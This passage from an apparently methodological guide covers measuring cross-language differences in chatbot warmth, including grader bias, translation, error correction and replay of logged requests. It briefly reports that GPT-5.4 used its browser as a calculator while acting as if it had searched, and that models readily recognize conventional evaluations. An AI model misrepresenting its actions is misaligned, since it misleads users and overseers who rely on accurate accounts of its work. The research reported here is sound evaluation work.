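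The two results are compatible. A grader that doesn't know which answer is right may favor the more familiar language, while Yin's graders could see that the two answers were the same and call a tie. Neither study measured warmth, and a grader that favors neither language when judging quality could still misread a polite stock phrase. A tester therefore has to check the grader on the specific trait being measured.

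### Grading in the original language or in translation

Grading answers in their original language preserves their tone, but the grader's scale can shift between languages. Translating every answer into English first lets the grader read only one language, but it can erase the tone being studied. The German informal *du* and formal *Sie* both become "you" in English, and a translator may make a curt sentence sound friendlier.

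Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, scored the same messages in their original languages and in English translation. They asked GPT-5 mini, in English, to write persuasive messages to a man or a woman in one of 15 other languages, such as a message asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts. GPT-4o compared the messages to men with those to women on 19 features, including warmth, directness and politeness. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate all the messages into English and repeated the grading.

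The pattern of differences across the 19 features was almost the same before and after translation, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.99. The overall size of the gender gap changed by 1–14% in 13 of the 15 languages, but by 20% in Slovak and 52% in Vietnamese. Pauli and colleagues don't explain the Vietnamese result. One possible reason is that Vietnamese speakers often use words such as *anh* ("older brother") and *chị* ("older sister") for "I" and "you", and an English translation usually loses them.

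This is good evidence that GPT-4o could compare two messages within most of these languages. It doesn't show that GPT-4o used the same scale in all of them. If it scored every Japanese message one point too high for politeness, the extra point would cancel out in the gap between messages to men and messages to women, and the correlation wouldn't change either.

In a separate comparison, GPT-4o rated the Japanese and German messages as more formal and polite than the English ones. A shift in the scale between languages could affect this comparison, and the researchers did not repeat it on translated messages. The difference may be real, but GPT-4o may also have given higher ratings for forms that are routine in Japanese and German grammar.

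A tester can grade the answers both in the original language and in translation, then compare the results. The tester should also translate the English answers into another language and back, so that every answer in the translated round is a translation. A gap that appears in both the originals and the translations is more credible. If it appears only in the originals, either the grader was biased or the translation removed real warmth, and only people who read the language can tell which. Anthropic's check on 800 translated conversations has the same limitation.

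### Several graders and native readers

Using graders from different developers reduces the risk that the result depends on one model's quirks. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (Basu, Kolari and Yu, 2025) found that, on a sample of answers to moral and legal questions, Qwen's grades averaged 0.5 points lower than Gemini's on a five-point scale, while GPT-5's averaged 0.6 points higher. A constant difference like this cancels out if the same graders score every language, but using one grader for Hindi and another for English would create a false gap between the languages.

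*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested whether voting makes graders more consistent. Five models graded correct answers to parallel tasks, covering 25 languages in all, so their verdicts should have been the same in every language. The average Fleiss' kappa between languages was only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

That figure makes the graders look less consistent than they were. Kappa can be low even when verdicts rarely differ between languages, if a grader gives nearly every answer the same verdict. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers in a reading task, so its verdicts in two languages must have matched at least 95% of the time on average, yet its kappa was 0.14.

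For yes-or-no verdicts, a majority vote among three graders had a much higher kappa than the worst grader in four of five tasks. In the reading task, kappa was 0.07 for the worst grader and 0.32 for the vote. But the vote beat the best of the three graders in only two tasks. Asking one grader to explain its grades also helped a little.

Taking a majority vote among graders can't remove an error they share. In the 23-language experiment, nearly every grader scored Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic near the top, so a majority vote would also have been too generous in those languages.

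Native readers are the best judges of how an answer comes across, but they don't necessarily use the same scale across languages either. A native reader of B may barely notice an expression of thanks that a foreigner would find charming. The tester has to decide whether "warm" means warmer than a native reader would expect or full of friendly words, and give every rater the same definition. Bilingual raters and the fixed sample answers can then help align the scales.

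Human ratings of tone are also noisy. When Pauli and colleagues asked people which of two texts was warmer or more direct, agreement on individual pairs was as low as 0.09 on a similar scale, though the average over many pairs still showed a clear difference. Each answer therefore needs several raters, and the tester should report how often they agree.

### Measuring the grader's errors and correcting the gap

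To validate a grader, the tester draws a random sample of the model's answers in each language, spread across the requests, and has native readers label them without seeing the grader's labels. For each language, this gives two numbers:

- s, the share of warm answers that the grader labels warm
- f, the share of plain answers that the grader wrongly labels warm

A grader's overall accuracy is not enough, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains. If 90% of answers are warm, a grader that labels every answer warm is 90% accurate but can't distinguish warm answers from plain ones.

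Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these error rates to correct the grader's overall rate, p:

Corrected warm rate = (p − f) / (s − f)

In the opening example, the correction gives (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 50% for A and (0.65 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 50% for B, so the false gap disappears. The correction matters even when the grader has the same error rates in both languages. With A's error rates in both, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 16.

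Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, subtracts the grader's average error in the human-rated sample from the grader's overall rate. In B, the grader's rate is 15 points too high in the sample, so the corrected rate is 65 − 15 = 50%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that this method is more precise than the error-rate formula in large samples.

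With 200 human-rated answers in each language and an unlimited number of automatic labels, their formulas give these results for the example:

| Method | Estimated gap | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's labels, uncorrected | 15 points | close to 0 |
| Human ratings alone | 0 points | ±9.8 points |
| Error-rate formula | 0 points | ±12.4 points |
| Subtracting the average error | 0 points | ±7.9 points |

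The uncorrected estimate looks the most certain but is the only wrong one. The error-rate formula does worse here than ignoring the grader, because B's error rates are high and are measured roughly, from 200 ratings. More automatic labels would not help, and subtracting the average error would take about 500 human-rated answers per language to reach a margin of 5 points. These margins exclude the uncertainty from the choice of requests, which the tester has to add.

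The more precise method also needs a more representative sample. Suppose the tester takes the human-rated answers in B from a log in which 70% of answers are warm. The grader's rate would be only 5 points too high there, and subtracting 5 from the audit's 65% would give 60% instead of the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues show that the error-rate formula still works here if s and f are the same in the log as in the audit. They may differ, because polite stock phrases could mislead the grader more often in feedback than in emotional support. Having people rate a random sample of the audit's answers avoids the problem. In an adjusted log, the human-rated answers need the same weights as the rest of the conversations.

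Researchers need the most human ratings in the languages where the grader makes the most errors, but they often check the grader in the languages where checking is easiest. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model graders in multilingual or less-resourced settings. In 23 of them, researchers compared the grader with human or reference labels in at least one language, though not always in every language they used. In one paper, researchers built a grader for conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English.

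## Using logs and paired prompts together

An adjusted log and a paired audit can disagree about the same model, even when native readers have checked the grader. In the running example's log, the model gives warm answers to 40% of feedback requests in language A and 50% in language B, and to 80% of support requests in both languages. Adjusting for the kind of request leaves a 10-point gap in feedback. An audit of 60 carefully written business plans might find almost no gap. Both results could be correct, because B's users may write their requests differently from A's, and few of them may send anything like the audit's plans.

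*Replay* combines the two designs by using logged requests in a paired experiment. The tester translates each request and gives the model both versions.

| | Adjusted log | Paired audit | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | The gap between languages among requests with the same recorded features | The model effect for requests the tester chose | The model effect for requests users sent |
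| Main assumptions | The recorded features include everything about a request that differs between languages and affects the answer | The two versions are equivalent, and the chosen requests resemble real ones | The two versions are equivalent, and the model behaves in the test as it does in service |
| What it misses | Unrecorded differences in tone, detail and expertise | How often people make each request, and requests the tester didn't think of | Later turns, missing files and memory, and requests people have given up making |

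### How far an artificial prompt can be trusted

The main weakness of an audit is that its result may not hold outside the conditions of the study, a problem of *external validity*. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested how much those conditions matter, using more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. In one experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Each question appeared either on its own or within a request to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The researchers call this the deployment context.

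For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context significantly changed the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing the question did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). Context also significantly changed the other four models' choices, in between 15 of 60 comparisons (Llama 3.1 8B) and 33 of 60 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). These figures count significant results and don't measure the size of the changes.

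Compared with their own averages across contexts, all five models ranked richer "Global North" countries higher when they got the question on its own, and "Global South" countries higher when they were writing a video script. The bare question is therefore not a neutral baseline, and an audit that sends bare survey questions measures behavior in one particular context, which is a fairly unusual one for a chatbot. Placebo pairs won't reveal this problem because they change only the wording. A tester could find that rewording makes no difference and wrongly conclude that the result holds for whatever users ask.

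The experiment was only in English, so it doesn't show that gaps between languages depend on context. If writing a news article moved the Hindi and English answers by the same amount, the gap would stay the same. Context may matter less for tone than for forced choices. When nine models wrote freely on 100 topics, the typical difference in the emotions and personality traits that software detected was 0.3 percentage points. An auditor can check whether context changes the gap by putting the same request in several realistic settings in both languages. For example, the lunch-business plan could appear in a question about whether to go ahead, a draft of a loan application or a message to a hesitant sister.

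Basing the prompts on real conversations also helps. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) used English messages from WildChat to write 20 questions asking for advice, then put them to five fairly small models in six languages. A grader scored the answers lower in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Portuguese. Other graders tend to be generous to Hindi and Hebrew, so grading alone probably doesn't explain the lower scores. But the researchers wrote the questions in culturally neutral terms, which removed much of what made the original messages realistic. All the topics also came from people writing in English.

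### How replay works

Replay keeps the original messages. A basic version has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of opening requests from each language's log.
2. Translate each request into the other language, with the same checks as in an audit.
3. Send both versions several times to the model version that produced the log, and score the answers.
4. Average the paired differences for each kind of request, then weight those averages by how common each kind is in real use.

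The last step can be written as:

Model effect at B's mix = sum over kinds of request of (share of B's requests) × (average difference, B minus A)

The weights let the tester sample rare kinds of request more heavily without distorting the total. They also determine whose experience the result describes. If every request has the same weight, the result describes the average request, which may come from a heavy user, so a tester who wants to describe the average person should average within each user first.

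Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on replay in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the opening parts of real ChatGPT conversations and had a different model write the next reply, to predict how often that model would misbehave after release. Their method is the same except that they didn't translate anything or compare languages. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate of a type of misbehavior would rise or fall in 84% of the cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models.

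Using real requests also makes it harder for a model to recognize a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify evaluations, it flagged at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. Stiff translations could make the requests seem somewhat artificial again.

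A model can still behave differently in replay than in the live product. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, compared the results with its live behavior, and traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live system.

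A tester comparing languages can do the same by sending B's requests again in B. Suppose 50% of the logged answers to B's feedback requests are warm, but when the requests are replayed, 46% of the answers are warm in B and 43% in A. The model effect is 46 − 43 = 3 points. Comparing the logged 50% with the replayed 43% would give 7 points, because it counts the change in setup as an effect of language.

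Researchers outside the AI companies can replay public logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations through recent OpenAI models. The rates of misbehavior were typically within a factor of three of the real ones, even though the conversations were two to three years old. That is surprisingly accurate for rare failures whose rates vary by a factor of thousands, but too rough to measure a 3-point difference in warmth. Some of the error would cancel out in a comparison between languages if it affected both equally. But WildChat's users are unusual, so the weights would still reflect their requests rather than the general public's.

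### Dividing the 19-point gap into three parts

In the running example, the log has 52% warm answers in A and 71% in B. Standardization attributed 3 points of this 19-point gap to the model and 16 to B's users asking for support more often. If a faithful replay of B's feedback requests gives 50% warm answers in B and 47% in A, the model effect for feedback is 3 points, not 10. The other 7 points are the difference between the 47% that B's requests get in A and the 40% that A's own requests get there. Both figures are for answers in A, so the language of the request can't explain the difference. B's users may write more warmly, for example, or more of them may be beginners.

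For support, suppose that replay finds no difference. B's mix is 30% feedback and 70% support, so the full split is:

| Part of the gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Model effect | 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0 | 0.9 |
| User differences within the same task | 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 0 | 2.1 |
| Task mix | 68 − 52 | 16.0 |
| Total | 71 − 52 | 19.0 |

A developer who removed the model effect completely would reduce the gap in the log by only about one point.

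The split depends on the reference mix, as it did in the two-part version. If A's feedback requests also get 3 points more warmth when translated into B, then with A's mix as the reference, the model effect is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points, user differences within the task account for 4.9, and task mix accounts for 12.

It also depends on replaying the support requests, even though the log shows no gap there. Suppose the model is 4 points warmer in B for support, but B's users write support requests that get answers 4 points less warm. The log would still show 80% in both languages. The model effect at B's mix would be 0.9 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.7 points, and user differences within tasks would be −0.7 points.

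The support requests also contribute most of the uncertainty. If replay has a margin of error of 4 points for each kind of request, feedback adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points to the margin and support adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The combined margin for the model effect of 0.9 is about 3 points. The tester could reduce it most by replaying more support requests, even though the difference appeared in the feedback requests.

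The calculation assumes that the grader uses the same scale in both languages and that the replayed requests represent the whole log. The three parts will add up to the gap only if the tester removes from the log totals any requests that have no counterpart in the other language, such as checks of B's spelling.

Finally, the translations have to be equivalent. Suppose that translation lowers the share of warm answers by 2 points. B's feedback requests would then get warm answers 50% of the time in B and 45% in A, a gap of 5 points, while A's would get them 41% of the time in B and 40% in A, a gap of 1. Replaying in both directions reveals this discrepancy, and the average gap of 3 points is correct if translation has the same effect both ways. But the gaps can also differ because the language of a request affects the model's answers to A's and B's requests differently. To tell which, the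 tester can translate some requests into the other language and back, then compare the answers with those to the originals.

### What replay leaves out

A natural-sounding translation can be unfaithful if it tidies up a confused message, and the model may respond better to the tidier version. *Lost in Translation*, the study of non-native English, measured the effect of fluency with writing requests that included real Chinese prompts translated into English at different levels of fluency. Across 34 models, a one-point improvement in a single aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary or organization, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Spelling mistakes made little difference, but the models tended to respond to weak organization and vocabulary with weaker writing. Translators working on a replay should therefore preserve rambling and vagueness, even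 though doing so goes against their training.

Privacy rules also limit which requests a tester can use. OpenAI says it removed identifying information before replaying conversations and used only those from people who allow this use of their data. The researchers also left out temporary chats and business accounts. If B's users put their most personal questions in temporary chats more often than A's users do, the replay will underrepresent those questions in B. Removing names and places can change how the model responds, so the tester should send the edited text in both languages. Comparing the original in one language with an edited translation in the other would mix the effects of language and editing.

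Some of what the model originally received may also be missing. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with attached files because of technical problems. In a study of feedback, this could remove many of the most relevant requests, because people often attach the draft they want the assistant to read. If the model had access to memory from past chats, its input may also have included details such as the user's nervousness about a job interview. If the tester leaves that memory out, the replay measures how the model responds without any background on the user.

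Later turns are harder because each message depends partly on the answers before it. If the model's first answer had been cooler, the user's second message might have been different. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that ChatGPT and its users adapted to each other's wording in all eight WildChat languages it examined, though ChatGPT adapted more.

The tester can, for example, translate a conversation through the user's fifth message and have the model write only the fifth answer. This measures the effect of language at that point with the history held fixed. But the history includes four translated answers that the model first gave in B. If they were unusually warm, the model may continue in the same tone in A, which would make the measured gap smaller than the gap between conversations held entirely in A and entirely in B.

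The alternative is to have another model play the user, but that model may not behave like a real user. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service assistants, found that simulated conversations were substantially longer than real ones. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their predictions. When comparing languages, it makes sense to replay opening requests first and report any results for later turns separately.

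### Checking log adjustment against an experiment

Replay can also show whether an adjustment of the logs works. The economist Robert LaLonde set the model for this kind of check in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). He used an American job training program from the 1970s that had randomly assigned disadvantaged workers to either a guaranteed temporary job or no help. Comparing the two groups showed that the program raised later annual earnings by $851 for women and $886 for men.

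LaLonde then set the experiment's control group aside. In its place, he used people from national surveys and tried to adjust for their differences from the trainees, as an economist without an experiment would have to do. Some of the estimates for men were:

| Comparison group | No adjustment | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Adjusted for all recorded features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment's control group | +$886 | +$798 | +$662 |
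| Male heads of household | −$15,578 | −$8,067 | −$1,228 |
| Men in a large population survey | −$8,870 | −$4,416 | −$805 |
| Poor, unemployed men from the same survey | −$1,300 | +$224 | +$1,466 |

More adjustment brought the estimates using the large survey groups closer to the experimental result, but they still had the wrong sign. With the poor, unemployed men, the fullest adjustment overshot the experimental result.

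Ordinary checks didn't always catch the error. One comparison group of women was about seven years older on average than the experiment's controls, but closely resembled them in schooling, race and earlier earnings. The estimate based on this group was about $2,100 too high, even though an economist would have had good reason to trust it.

Methods have improved since then, with mixed results. In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2024) reanalyzed part of the data with modern methods. With one survey as the comparison group, several methods came close to the experimental benchmark of $1,794. With the other, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. When Imbens and Xu kept only people who had close counterparts in the second survey, the methods agreed better with each other, but all their estimates were negative, while the experimental benchmark was +$306. The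 estimates were too imprecise for that difference to be significant, but agreement between methods did not guarantee accuracy.

An average estimate can be correct even when the estimates for subgroups are wrong. In the survey where the average matched the experiment, the estimated effects for different kinds of men ranged from −$5,667 to +$7,102, compared with −$236 to +$3,817 in the experiment.

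An analyst can copy LaLonde's test by choosing the adjustment method in advance, applying it to the conversation log, and comparing the result with replay for each kind of request. In the example, the estimate for feedback is 10 points from the adjusted log and 3 from replay. The analyst can then add features such as tone or expertise to the adjustment and see whether the log estimate moves toward 3.

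Replay allows an even more direct test. The analyst takes the answers to B's feedback requests translated into A, compares them with the answers to A's own requests, and applies the same adjustment. Every answer is in A, so the model effect is zero by construction. Any remaining gap, such as the 7 points between 47% and 40%, comes from differences between the requests that the adjustment missed. Imbens and Xu recommend similar placebo tests, in which the true effect must be zero. In the training data, these tests mostly failed.

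Replay is a less reliable benchmark than random assignment. If the translators made B's friendly requests sound flat in A, the model would answer them less warmly and replay would overstate the model effect. When the log and replay estimates disagree, the error could be in the adjustment or in the translations, so native readers should check the translations before the analyst blames the adjustment. An adjustment that works for one pair of languages may also not work for another, just as the same adjustment gave LaLonde different answers with different comparison groups.

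With only one language pair, reporting the log and replay results separately is probably more informative than combining them. The usual average gives more weight to precise estimates, and the log's estimate is more precise because the log is so much larger. Suppose the log gives 10 points with a margin of error of 1, and replay gives 3 points with a margin of 4. The average would be 9.6, so the replay result would barely affect it, even though the log's margin of error doesn't include its bias. *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (2025) proposes a more careful way to combine experimental and observational data, and tests it on LaLonde's data.

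### The same person in two languages

Another possible design compares the answers the same person gets when writing to the assistant in different languages. This controls for age, education and anything else about the person that stays the same, but not for what they ask, because people often choose a language to suit the topic.

A user who mostly asked for feedback in language A and for support in language B would get warm answers more often in B even if the model treated both languages alike. Comparing only requests of the same kind would remove this gap, but the user might still write more casually in one language or use it for easier questions.

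The assistant's own mistakes can also make people switch languages. Bush and colleagues classified why students in Curaçao and Aruba changed language mid-conversation, and the causes included the chatbot misunderstanding them or replying in the wrong language. One student wrote in Dutch, got a muddled reply that mixed in the local Creole, and answered in English that they had not understood the question. Comparing this student's Dutch and English messages would mean comparing an ordinary exchange with one that had already gone wrong. Using only the first message of each conversation avoids this problem, though a bad experience in an earlier conversation could still affect which language the person chooses.

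Without further controls, the design measures how a multilingual person's experience differs between languages, but not how much of that difference comes from the model. It also provides no evidence about people who use only one language.

Random assignment would make the design much stronger. Researchers could ask bilingual volunteers to list things they want help with, then choose the language for each request at random. The difference in answers would be the full effect of switching languages for these people, including any change in how they write. Volunteers could then write each request in the other language too. Sending the two versions in separate conversations would turn the design into a paired audit with real users' wording. Volunteers should write half the requests first in one language and half first in the other, because the second version may read like a translation of the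 first.

### Before and after a model update

A company can also track each language before and after it changes the model. Suppose warm answers rise from 52% to 55% in language A and fall from 71% to 68% in language B, so the gap shrinks by 6 points. If the users and their requests stayed the same, the update caused the change. Economists call this comparison *difference-in-differences*.

The method can't show how large the model effect was before or after the update, because any stable difference between the languages cancels out, whether it comes from the users or the model. If the model was 10 points colder in B both before and after the update, the method would show no change.

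Even with stable users, a change in the gap doesn't prove that the update affected the languages differently. Suppose the new model's share of warm answers rises by 10 percentage points for feedback requests in both languages and stays the same for support requests. Feedback makes up 70% of A's requests and 30% of B's, so overall warmth rises by 7 points in A and 3 in B. The gap shrinks by 4 points, although the update had the same effect on each kind of request in both languages. The analyst should compare the changes within each kind of request, or apply one fixed mix of requests to both languages.

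It can also be hard to tell when a model changed. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) asked models the same questions repeatedly and found sudden, lasting changes in their answers on three dates. One date matched an update to GPT-4o, but the researchers could not explain the other two. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots daily and found a clear break when Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new interface. On five of the eight measures, the values from the days before the move did not overlap with those from the days after. Mistral did not say which model was behind the new interface, and it moved accounts in phases, so two users could have had different systems on the same day. Some logs avoid this problem. WildChat records the exact model version, so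 Kireyev could separate one version of GPT-4 from another.

Users may change at the same time as the model. *Large Language Lovers*, a 2026 study of people with AI companions, found that when OpenAI released GPT-5, Reddit posts about model changes jumped and posts sharing creative work fell sharply. If users of one language reacted more strongly to an update than users of another, the comparison would count their reaction as an effect of the model.

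Newcomers can have a similar effect. In Hicke and Tomlinson's Bing Copilot data, the user population changed about three times as much as individual users did. Following only people who used the assistant both before and after the update would remove most of that difference, though the results would then describe only established users.

Behavior also varies when there is no new model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehavior varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusted the system during that time. An analyst should therefore run the same comparison on dates without an update. If the gap between languages often moves by 6 points in a month without an update, a 6-point change after an update is weak evidence that the update caused it.

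A company that still has the old model can avoid most of these problems by replaying one fixed set of requests through both versions. If the set contains every request in both languages, the company can measure the model effect before and after the update, and how much it changed.
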